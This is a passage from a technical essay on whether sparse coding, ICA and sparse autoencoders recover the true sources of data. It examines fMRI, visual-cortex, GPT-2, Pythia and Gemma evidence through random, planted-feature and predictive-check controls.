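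*Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks* (Xie, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) later compared the methods by how well they predicted what a person was doing during a scan. The study extracted 20 or 50 maps from each of 304 scans, taken from 51 people, and used the maps' changing weights to predict whether the person was watching a video, listening to an audio cue or resting. Sparse coding with an ℓ₁ penalty consistently predicted this better than four versions of ICA. Xie and colleagues suggest that algorithms which enforce sparsity may capture the underlying processes better.

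Higher accuracy shows that the maps carry more usable information about the task, but not that brain activity arose from sparse sources, because a classifier can benefit from maps that combine or divide the true sources in a convenient way. An algorithm's success is also weak evidence for the assumption behind it because sparse coding and ICA sometimes optimise nearly the same objective. The ℓ₁ penalty corresponds to independent Laplace sources, and Daubechies and colleagues point out that InfoMax and FastICA implicitly assume sources from the same family of distributions. A researcher who gets useful maps with the ℓ₁ penalty can attribute that success to independence, sparsity or heavy tails, since the maps are the same under each explanation.

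Some later methods pursue independence and sparsity together. *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging* (2025) describes an objective that adds an ℓ₁ penalty to a measure of dependence. *Development of ICA and IVA Algorithms with Application to Medical Image Analysis* (2018) varies the weight on each goal in simulated fMRI data and finds that choosing the weights carefully improves the recovered sources in some scenarios. Combining the two goals is sensible for building tools, but it doesn't show which assumption the brain satisfies.

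### Neurons as an outside check

Vision researchers could compare a learned dictionary with decades of recordings from "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex of animals. These cells respond to edges or bars at a particular position, orientation and scale.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a dictionary of 192 columns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. Their objective combined squared reconstruction error with a penalty on spreading activity over many coefficients. They had already checked on artificial images that the method could recover sparse components. After training on the photographs, most columns looked like small, localised edges. PCA on similar patches gave patterns that extended across the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble the receptive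 fields of simple cells.

The columns resembled simple cells closely but not exactly. Their spatial-frequency bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and their length-to-width ratio averaged 1.3, compared with about 2.

The algorithm had no access to the recordings and could have produced patterns that no cell responds to, as PCA did. The match is therefore independent evidence that the visual cortex uses something like a sparse code.

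It is much weaker evidence that sparse sources generate images. To draw that conclusion, we would need to assume that the cortex evolved to recover the causes of its input, and that these causes add together. In photographs they often don't, since a nearby object hides whatever is behind it. An edge-shaped column could help describe such an image even though nothing in the scene corresponds to a fixed pattern added to other patterns.

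The match also doesn't favour sparsity over independence. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) note in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that many statistical models produce oriented filters when they reduce dependence beyond simple correlations, and that linear ICA is the simplest of them. If ICA and sparse coding both predict cells with oriented filters, finding such cells doesn't show which model is right.

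A different outside check went against ICA. In *The Independent Components of Natural Images are Perceptually Dependent*, Bethge, Wiecki and Wichmann asked people to predict missing coefficients in patches of natural images. The worse people are at predicting one coefficient from the rest, the more independent the coefficients are to a human observer. By this measure, the ICA components were significantly more dependent than a standard set of cosine patterns. Components can resemble neurons in the visual cortex and still fail a test of independence based on human perception.

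### Heavy tails without edges

In a test on the images themselves, Olshausen and Field reported the kurtosis of the coefficients, a measure of sparsity. It was 7.0 with random columns before training, which they attribute to the procedure favouring sparse codes, and 20 with the trained dictionary, so only the increase can be evidence about the learned columns.

Changes in local contrast can also produce heavy tails. A patch of clear sky is nearly uniform, while foliage varies a lot, so almost any filter that ignores overall brightness will give small outputs on sky and large ones on foliage. If a filter's output is Gaussian within each kind of patch, with a standard deviation of 1 in the smooth 90% of patches and 5 in the remaining 10%, its excess kurtosis over all patches is 13.5, although the filter doesn't match any hidden source.

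If contrast is responsible, dividing out each patch's contrast should make the outputs more Gaussian. Iyer and Burge (2018) tested model neurons with oriented filters like those in early visual cortex, and found that responses to natural images had a Gaussian distribution when each image was normalised by a factor specific to the feature. High kurtosis in the unnormalised responses is therefore weak evidence for sparse sources.

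Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, measured how well ICA achieves its stated goal of independent coefficients on images. He used the multi-information, the sum of the coefficients' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero if the coefficients are independent. Bethge compared ICA with PCA, a random decorrelating transformation and several other methods, on patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. All the decorrelating transformations came within 5% of one another, despite their very different filter shapes. The extra gain from ICA was always less than 2%.

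The small gain doesn't refute the ICA model by itself. A Laplace variable's entropy is only 0.10 bits below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. So even if independent Laplace sources had generated the patches, decorrelation would have left at most 0.10 bits of dependence per dimension for ICA to remove, though sparser sources would leave more. To decide whether the remaining dependence fits ICA or something else, we need to compare ICA with a rival model of the same images.

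### Comparing models on new data

Held-out likelihood is a general way to make such comparisons. It works as follows:

1. Write each model as a probability density q(x) over all possible data points.
2. Fit its adjustable parts to one portion of the data.
3. Compute log q(x) for every data point in the rest, and take the average.
4. Subtract one model's average from the other's. With independent data points, multiplying the difference by their number gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

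For ICA with as many sources as dimensions, the density is given by

log q(x) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(wᵢ · x) + log |det W|

where W is the inverse of the mixing matrix, wᵢ is its i-th row, and pᵢ is the assumed distribution of source i. The last term accounts for stretching and shrinking. Without it, an analyst could raise the score of a model with a peak at zero simply by shrinking every source towards zero.

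If the data really come from a distribution p, the expected score is

E[log q(x)] = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data and is the same for every model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only if they match. The difference between two models' scores therefore shows which model is closer to p. But nobody knows H(p) for images or for activations, so the scores don't show how far the better model is from p.

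As an example, the table shows the expected scores of three models on the previous section's 100-dimensional elliptical data, whose variance was either 0.2 or 1.8. Scores are relative to a Gaussian and measured in natural logarithms.

| Model | Expected gain over a Gaussian, per data point |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 |
| 100 independent Laplace sources, in any rotation | 6.3 |
| Elliptical model that generated the data | 24.8 |

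With 10,000 held-out points, the expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of the ICA model over the Gaussian is about 63,000. Anyone who compared only those two models would find overwhelming evidence for the ICA model, even though it is false and its directions are arbitrary. Holding out data protects against overfitting, but it can't make up for leaving other models out of the comparison.

In *Natural image coding in V1*, Eichhorn and colleagues compared ICA with PCA on natural images using three measures: multi-information, average log-loss (the held-out score with its sign reversed), and the number of bits needed to store an image at a given quality. ICA had a small advantage, but a spherically symmetric model with only two parameters fitted the images significantly better than ICA did. This model has no preferred directions, so ICA's advantage over PCA was not evidence that its directions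 were the sources of the images.

The spherical model's better score shows only that it describes those images better than independent linear sources do, not that it is true. A sparse model with an overcomplete dictionary and dependent codes was another possibility, and we can't infer how well it would have done from the scores of the other two.

Entering a sparse coding model in such a comparison takes more work. Its density adds up the contributions of all possible codes:

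q(x) = ∫ p(x | s) p(s) ds

Here p(s) is the assumed distribution of the codes, and p(x | s) describes the noise around As. Averaging over possible dictionaries as well gives the marginal likelihood of a whole data set, which can be used to choose the sparsity and the number of columns. A larger dictionary can accommodate more kinds of data, so it has to spread its probability more thinly. It has a higher marginal likelihood only if the extra columns improve the fit enough to make up for this. The size chosen this way still depends on the assumed distribution of the codes, so it isn't a direct count of the sources.

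These integrals can rarely be calculated exactly. Approximations often give only a lower bound on the likelihood, and a model can then score worse than another because its bound is loose.

A standard SAE can't be compared with an elliptical model of the same activations without further assumptions, because it returns a code and a reconstruction for each activation but doesn't assign a probability to either. Reconstruction error can't replace those probabilities. It doesn't account for how improbable the codes are, and an analyst can usually reduce it just by allowing more active columns. A researcher would first have to specify how often the SAE's columns are active together, how strong they are, and how the reconstruction errors are distributed.

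## What do controls with random parts or planted features show?

In a control, researchers run the same SAE on data whose structure they already know and compare the results with those from real activations. This comparison doesn't require a probability for every activation.

A negative control removes what the method is supposed to find, so anything the method still reports is a false positive. A positive control plants known features, so researchers can count how many the method misses. Positive controls can help estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and negative controls can help estimate the denominator. But each estimate applies only to the kind of data the researchers built. It also isn't always obvious what a negative control has removed.

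### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of untrained copy. For the first, they redrew every weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. For the second, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and redrew the other matrices in the same way. The third used Pythia's weights from before its first training step.

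Another variant kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise every time the token appeared.

The readability scores are based on 100 features sampled from each SAE. A language model described each feature from examples of text where it was active, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise variant scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

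Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the text already has sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Multiplying x = As plus noise by a matrix W gives Wx = (WA)s plus noise, which has the same sparse code s but a different dictionary, WA. The other is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a random two-layer network, the outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely as the outputs from planted sparse data. They leave open which explanation matters more for transformers.

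The first explanation has a basis in how transformers work. A Pythia model starts with the embedding of the current token. Whether the embeddings are trained or random, this is an exact 1-sparse mixture if the dictionary has one column per token in the vocabulary. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, so the token's direction can remain detectable in later layers. The features from random models are consistent with this, since one was active on "papers", another on "trainers" and another on "Fest".

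An SAE that returns a column for "papers" has arguably found a real source. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 columns, enough to give every token its own, while those for the smallest had about 33,000. This may partly explain why random models came closer to trained ones as model size increased.

Random weights therefore remove learned computation but may leave sparse sources in place. The overlap in scores is good evidence that readable features needn't reflect anything the network learned, but it is hardly evidence that no sparse description exists.

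Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens while still matching their descriptions. In random models, most features were active on only one or a few tokens. They regard this as a preliminary measure of how abstract a feature is, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

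### SAEs with random parts

A second kind of negative control keeps the trained language model and stops part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such variants:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary columns that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions. The dictionary and the activation thresholds learn.
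- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random columns and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The random variants were compared with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 columns. In the headline results, the random variants scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

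Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from one or a few entries of the code. Causal editing tests whether swapping some entries can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit to the activation for "Paris" might change the model's answer for the city's country to Japan, but its answer for the language should still be French.

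The headline figures come from different variants. These are the results for BatchTopK, an SAE that fixes the average number of active units over a batch of tokens and lets it vary from token to token (160 per token here):

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one unit | Probing with five units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
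| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single variant matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one unit, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

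Still, chance accuracy in probing is 0.50, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

Another reason is that probing and interpretability scores depend on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen-decoder control still has a fully trained encoder. Freezing the encoder is therefore a stricter control for these two measures. It lost more of the probing score, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

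The causal editing result depends on the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a column to turn by up to 37 degrees. If a true feature is perpendicular to the column's starting direction w, the column can become

d = 0.8w + 0.6f

where f is the feature's direction, and its similarity with the feature is then 0.6. By comparison, the best match for a given direction among 73,728 evenly distributed random columns in 2,304 dimensions would typically be only about 0.09.

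Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within the columns' reach is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen column almost certainly can't match a feature to within 0.8. They infer that the variant must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions, but that doesn't follow when each column can learn this much about a feature.

With a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, a column can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. With the decoder completely frozen, the score was about 0.55.

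A score of 0.55 may be close to what an SAE gets without useful features. The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE on the same layer scored 0.527. These close scores therefore mostly show that neither SAE was much use for editing.

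Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs and are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The probing results support that conclusion, but the editing results support it less well than the headline suggests. Neither set of results is much evidence for or against the generative model, because an SAE with random columns could still get useful codes from Gemma's activations even if they were perfect sparse mixtures.

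### Gaussian copies of the activations

To remove the sparse sources themselves, a researcher has to change the data. The simplest way is to make a Gaussian copy:

1. Estimate the mean μ and covariance C of the real activations.
2. Draw vectors g of independent standard Gaussian numbers and set x = μ + C^½g.
3. Train the same kind of SAE on the copy, with the same k and number of columns, and calculate the same scores.

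The copy has the same correlations between dimensions as the real activations, but no sparse sources. If an SAE reconstructs both equally well, its low error on the real activations is not evidence of anything beyond their covariance.

Covariance alone can produce a good sparse fit, even if the data have no sparse sources. If the data have mean zero and 40 perpendicular directions carry 80% of the variance, an SAE can explain that 80% with 40 active units per data point. It does this with two columns for each direction, one pointing each way, so that one column in each pair is active for every data point.

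Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders show a related effect. An SAE with random decoder columns drawn with the covariance of the activations explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for one with columns spread evenly over all directions. But they trained both SAEs on real activations, so this wasn't a test on featureless data.

Heap and colleagues came closer to the full control by making Gaussian data with the same mean and variance as two other data sets. One had planted sparse features, and the other consisted of word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. At the same level of variance explained, SAEs encoded the planted data much more sparsely than its Gaussian control. The advantage was smaller for the word vectors. This suggests the word vectors have some structure that a Gaussian lacks, though GloVe vectors aren't activations of a language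 model. The controls also matched the variance but not the correlations, which made the 40-direction example easy.

Gaussian copies are a weak control, because activations could be non-Gaussian simply because their lengths vary. To build a stricter control, the researcher whitens the activations, replaces each one with a randomly oriented vector of the same length, and then reverses the whitening. The resulting data set is elliptical and has the same mean, covariance and whitened lengths as the original.

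An SAE could fit real activations better than both copies even if the activations weren't sparse mixtures. For example, if a layer represented the time of year as a point on a circle, the SAE could use that circle, which the copies wouldn't preserve. A clearly better fit to the real activations would show that covariance and length don't explain the fit, but continuous features could still explain it.

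### Planting the features

Positive controls have produced both near-perfect recovery and almost complete failure. Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data made with a recipe that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published in 2022. Each data point combines about five of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Some directions occur much more often than others, and their occurrences are correlated. With an ℓ₁ penalty in the right range and enough columns, the SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly.

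Korznikov and colleagues object that planted tests like this typically have only about two features per dimension, while researchers often give SAEs 32 or more columns per dimension. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of columns and active units.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some column had a similarity above 0.8 with it. Two other designs also recovered almost none, while TopK, which activates exactly 20 units for every data point, recovered 99.9%. When the features varied widely in frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

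Part of the difficulty comes from crowding. Suppose the directions are random and every active feature has strength 1. The inner product of an activation with the direction of an inactive feature then has mean zero and variance equal to the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, its standard deviation is 0.45. About 40 inactive features would have an inner product above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features.

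| Setting | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Inactive features expected above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues' recipe | 256 | 512 | 5 | under 10⁻⁹ |
| Korznikov and colleagues' planted data | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 40 |
| Gemma, if its features matched the SAE's size and k | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 5 |

An encoder that only compared each activation with the true directions would make many mistakes in the second setting. The planted data have as many features per dimension as the Gemma SAEs have columns per dimension, but more features are active per dimension. TopK's success shows that the data still contained enough information to find the directions. But its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen variants were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

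The results also show a weakness in using reconstruction error as evidence. In data that satisfied the sparse model exactly, SAEs that explained about 70% of the variance missed more than 90% of the features.

### A closer imitation of language

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger planted data set with some of the complications expected in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Most features belong to a hierarchy, with "golden retriever" under "dog", for example, and a feature in the hierarchy can be active only when its parent is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", cannot be active together. Feature frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution, and features are weakly correlated.

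The calculation above gives an expected 0.02 inactive features above 1, so crowding is slight. SAEs still made many mistakes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE unit to a planted feature and scored it by F1, which combines the share of the unit's activations that were correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detected. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the SAEs' input activations contained enough information for a higher score.

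The Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the data without the rest, recovered the features best, though its reconstructions were comparatively poor. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but was poor at recovering features. It chooses columns one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They think its more flexible encoder exploits chance overlaps between features. A lower reconstruction error can therefore accompany a worse dictionary, so it is risky to choose between SAEs by their error on real activations.

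All these SAEs had 4,096 columns for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has columns. With so few columns, the SAEs couldn't have returned the complete dictionary, and the uniqueness theorems, which assume the right number of columns, don't apply. Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, used SAEs with the right number of columns when they found near-perfect agreement between runs on synthetic data.

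The same two researchers argued in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that setting the wrong number of active units can also make an SAE learn the wrong directions. A small example shows how. Let a be the direction for "dog" and b a perpendicular direction for "golden retriever", both of length 1. Text about other dogs gives the activation a, and text about golden retrievers gives a + b. If an SAE has two columns but can activate only one per token, the true columns, a and b, can't reconstruct a + b. The columns a and (a + b)/√2 reconstruct everything exactly, so training will favour them, although the second has a similarity of only 0.71 with b.

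If the SAE can activate two units, the true columns also fit exactly. The mixed columns still fit exactly too, because b never occurs without a, and they need fewer active units on average. An ideal sparse code for this data would therefore still use the wrong columns. Nobody knows the correct number of active units for real activations, so researchers can't rule out such errors by choosing k carefully.

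### Testing the scores themselves

Planted data can also show whether the scores used on language models measure recovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their columns matched the planted directions. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, with 4,096 of the planted directions and the correct code for each data point.

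One benchmark measures whether removing selected units from the code corrects a biased classifier. At its usual setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it removed more units, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Scores on this benchmark therefore provide little evidence that an SAE has the right features and no evidence that it has the wrong ones.

Sparse probing scores tracked recovery better. For single features that the SAEs had room to represent, their rank correlation with the match to the planted directions was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many units the probe used. But the scores could also be high when recovery was mediocre. With 16 units, accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, while the average similarity between the SAEs' columns and the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation is therefore compatible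 with the frozen decoder's good probing results.

Chanin describes his audit as complementary to earlier work such as the frozen baselines. Training SAEs with frozen decoders on planted data would connect the two directly. The decoder columns would match the planted features only by chance, so probing would show how much of the score an SAE can get without recovering any directions.

This test couldn't include two of the benchmarks, one of which is automated interpretability, because planted features have no meaning in natural language. Readability is the main reason people believe in recovered features, and it is the hardest score to check with planted features.

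### From planted data to real activations

Planted data are built to satisfy the sparse generative model. If an SAE recovers every planted feature, this shows that the method works when the generative model is true, at least for data of that kind, but gives no evidence about whether the generative model is true of Gemma or Pythia.

If SAEs often fail on planted data, we should expect poor results on real activations even if the sparse generative model is true, so those results are only weak evidence against it. Suppose an SAE would give unstable features on 90% of data sets without sparse sources and on 80% of data sets with them. Finding unstable features on real activations would then lower the probability of the model only from 0.50 to 0.47. If a better method gave unstable features on only 10% of data sets with sparse sources, and still on 90% of those without, the same finding would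 lower the probability to 0.10. Progress on planted data would therefore make the model easier to test, because a failure on real activations would be stronger evidence against it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis", which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Their results show that SAEs have problems that would remain if the hypothesis were true. But they don't rule out that real activations also violate the hypothesis, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail on them.

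Several patterns that researchers have noticed in SAEs trained on language models also appeared in SAEs trained on the planted data, including the Matryoshka SAE's combination of good features and poor reconstruction, and the gap between SAEs and supervised classifiers. If the planted model predicts how SAEs behave on real activations, that is some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether data without sparse linear features would produce the same patterns, which the SynthSAEBench experiments didn't test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building synthetic data under other hypotheses, such as continuous features that cover a curved surface, and comparing how SAEs train on that data with how they train on language models.

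## Do real activations behave like samples from the assumed model?

Instead of planting features of their own choosing, researchers can fit the generative model to real activations and let it generate new ones. If the model is right, its artificial activations should be hard to tell apart from real activations that it hasn't seen. Statisticians call this comparison a predictive check. For an SAE, it would go as follows:

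1. Train the SAE on part of the activations, and record how often each column is active and how strongly.
2. Draw artificial codes. If the model says that the sources are independent, draw each entry separately from the values its column took on real tokens.
3. Multiply the codes by the dictionary, and add noise as large as the reconstruction error.
4. Choose a statistic that training didn't optimise, such as the spread of activation lengths or the effect on later layers.
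5. Compute it for the remaining real activations and for many artificial data sets. If the real value is far outside the artificial range, the model is wrong about that statistic.

The check can provide evidence against the model even though it uses recovered features. In the SAE whose twelve columns divide the time-of-year circle into months, each column is active on a twelfth of the text. If we draw the columns independently at that rate, 35% of the artificial activations have no active column and sit at the centre of the circle, where there are no real activations. Another 26% have two or more active columns, so "January" and "July" sometimes cancel out. Only 38% land near the circle.

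The comparison has to use activations and not codes, because a TopK SAE activates the same number of columns whatever the data.

A failed check doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In the circle example, the failure rules out independent columns, but sparse coding allows dependent codes. An analyst could respond by drawing pairs of columns together as often as they really co-occur, or by reusing whole codes from real tokens. But passing the check is weaker evidence the more the analyst borrows from the real codes. With whole codes, the artificial activations are just the SAE's reconstructions plus noise, and the check tests almost nothing beyond the reconstruction error.

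Passing is also weaker evidence because the model was built from the data it has to imitate, so it will match many statistics even if it is false. If an analyst runs ICA on the 100-dimensional elliptical data from earlier and draws each component independently, the kurtosis along every fitted axis will match because the analyst copied those distributions. But the variance of the squared length will be about 392 in the samples, compared with 6,728 in the data. A check of kurtosis alone would therefore pass a model with no true directions. Even a demanding statistic supports the model only if rival models would fail to match it.

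### Synthetic activations in GPT-2

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, ran a check of this kind using the network's response as the statistic. They took a real activation from near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token prompt, and moved it towards a target in 100 small steps. At each step they measured how far the final layer's output had moved. This output typically changes slowly at first and then jumps. They recorded the step at which it changed fastest.

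They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three kinds of target: other real activations, draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and synthetic activations made from SAE columns. To make the synthetic activations, they took the code of a real activation and replaced its active columns, keeping their number and strengths the same. One version used random columns, and another used columns that are active about as often as the originals. A "structured" version also tried to reproduce the angles between the strongest column and the others.

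The table compares the results with those for real targets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so a distance of 0 means the distributions are identical. With 1,000 cases of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a distance above about 0.06.

| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS distance, steps of fixed length | KS distance, steps as a share of the way to the target |
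|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian copy | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random SAE columns | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Columns of similar frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the structured version comes much closer to real activations than the others do. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are not just a "bag of SAE latents", a collection of features with no further structure.

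The last column weakens that conclusion. The structured recipe chooses a strongest column whose similarity to the starting activation's strongest column is about 0.42, to match the average similarity between two real activations. This puts structured targets closer to the starting point than the other synthetic ones, and closer targets reach the jump sooner. When every target is 100 steps away regardless of distance, the structured version loses most of its lead, and random columns do slightly better. Giglemiani and colleagues write that both frequency-matched versions beat random columns here too, but their KS distances show the opposite.

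All three synthetic versions do much better than the Gaussian copy on this second measure. This is some evidence that SAE columns capture structure in activations beyond their covariance, though that structure could be continuous.

A second experiment moved each kind of activation towards a random one. Real activations were the most stable, meaning they could be moved furthest before the network's final layer changed much. The structured activations were about as stable as the Gaussian ones, and the version matched only on frequency was the least stable. The SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to the difference.

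The synthetic activations failed this check, perhaps because Giglemiani and colleagues didn't control which columns occur together. A synthetic activation might contain French verb endings without French, a combination GPT-2 would never have encountered in training. Its later layers could treat such a combination as noise even if every real activation were an exact sparse mixture. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against independent sources than against sparse ones. It also covers only one layer of one small network.

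### What remains after the fit

If a fixed set of sparse features made up the whole of each activation, a large enough SAE with enough active columns should leave almost no error. In 2024, OpenAI researchers found signs that this doesn't happen. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error:

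L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log m − 0.042 log k · log m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Here m is the number of columns, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. For k = 32, the first term shrinks as m grows and is about 0.10 at 16 million columns, the size of their largest SAE. The second term is about 0.20 and doesn't depend on m, so the formula implies that a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the SAE was.

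Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant term, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. Too small a k would also leave an error that shrinks only slowly as columns are added. The term describes a trend over the sizes that people can train, not a strict mathematical limit, because, as they point out, an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with k = 1.

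Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error left by published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. If the error were unstructured noise, the activation would be a poor predictor of it. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. A linear function of the activation predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error vector was harder to predict, with 15–72% of its variance explained, depending on the SAE.

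Engels and colleagues explain this by adding a dense part to the sparse model:

activation = sparse sum of features + dense part

The SAE's error then has three components: the dense part, features the SAE hasn't learned, and mistakes in the features it has. They suggest that much of the predictable error consists of unlearned features. To explain why the squared length is predictable, they suppose that the features are perpendicular and that feature i always has strength sᵢ when it is active. Let a be the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. For any activation x, the inner product a · x is the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which equals the squared length of x. A linear function can therefore predict the squared length perfectly.

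The same test applied to whole activations gave nearly perfect predictions, which Engels and colleagues call reassuring for the view that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. But Gaussian data can also give good predictions if its mean isn't zero. Suppose a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has variance 1 in each, and its mean is √1,000 from the origin, about the typical distance of a point from the mean. A linear function then predicts 67% of the variation in squared length, or 89% if the mean is twice as far away. With mean zero it predicts none, because squared length is uncorrelated with every coordinate. Running the test on a Gaussian copy of the Gemma activations would show how much of the result comes from the mean alone.

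A predictable error vector has a similar weakness as evidence for missing features. If an SAE reconstructs some directions perfectly and ignores a perpendicular subspace, its error is the part of the activation in that subspace, which is an exact linear function of the activation whether the subspace holds sparse features, a circle or Gaussian noise.

In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active columns, the error that a linear function can't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, while the predictable error shrank. In other layers, the unpredictable error fell somewhat. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the unpredictable error and 54% when trained on the predictable error, and the features from the unpredictable error were slightly less readable. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for better codes lowered the total error by 3–5% but hardly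 changed the unpredictable part.

A test by Engels and colleagues on synthetic data suggests that this persistent error may consist mostly of mistakes that the SAE introduces, rather than parts of the activation that sparse features can't describe. They used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every feature, and added Gaussian noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of the unpredictable error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the output and only 0.14 with the noise in the activations. If the persistent error does come mostly from the SAE, it counts against the SAE more than against the assumed model.

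They also tried artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. As they removed features, the amount of unpredictable error formed a curve, whereas the SAE-based data had given a flat line. A sparse mixture therefore reproduced the pattern when it used the SAE's directions and codes, but not when it used random directions. As in GPT-2, something about how the features are arranged or combined seems to matter.

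### The arrangement of feature directions

The formula x = As allows any arrangement of the columns of A. In the usual account of superposition, features overlap only because there are too many for them all to be perpendicular, and it doesn't matter which ones are close together. Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that this account leaves out important structure, and Engels and colleagues cite his argument as one of the challenges to the simple linear picture.

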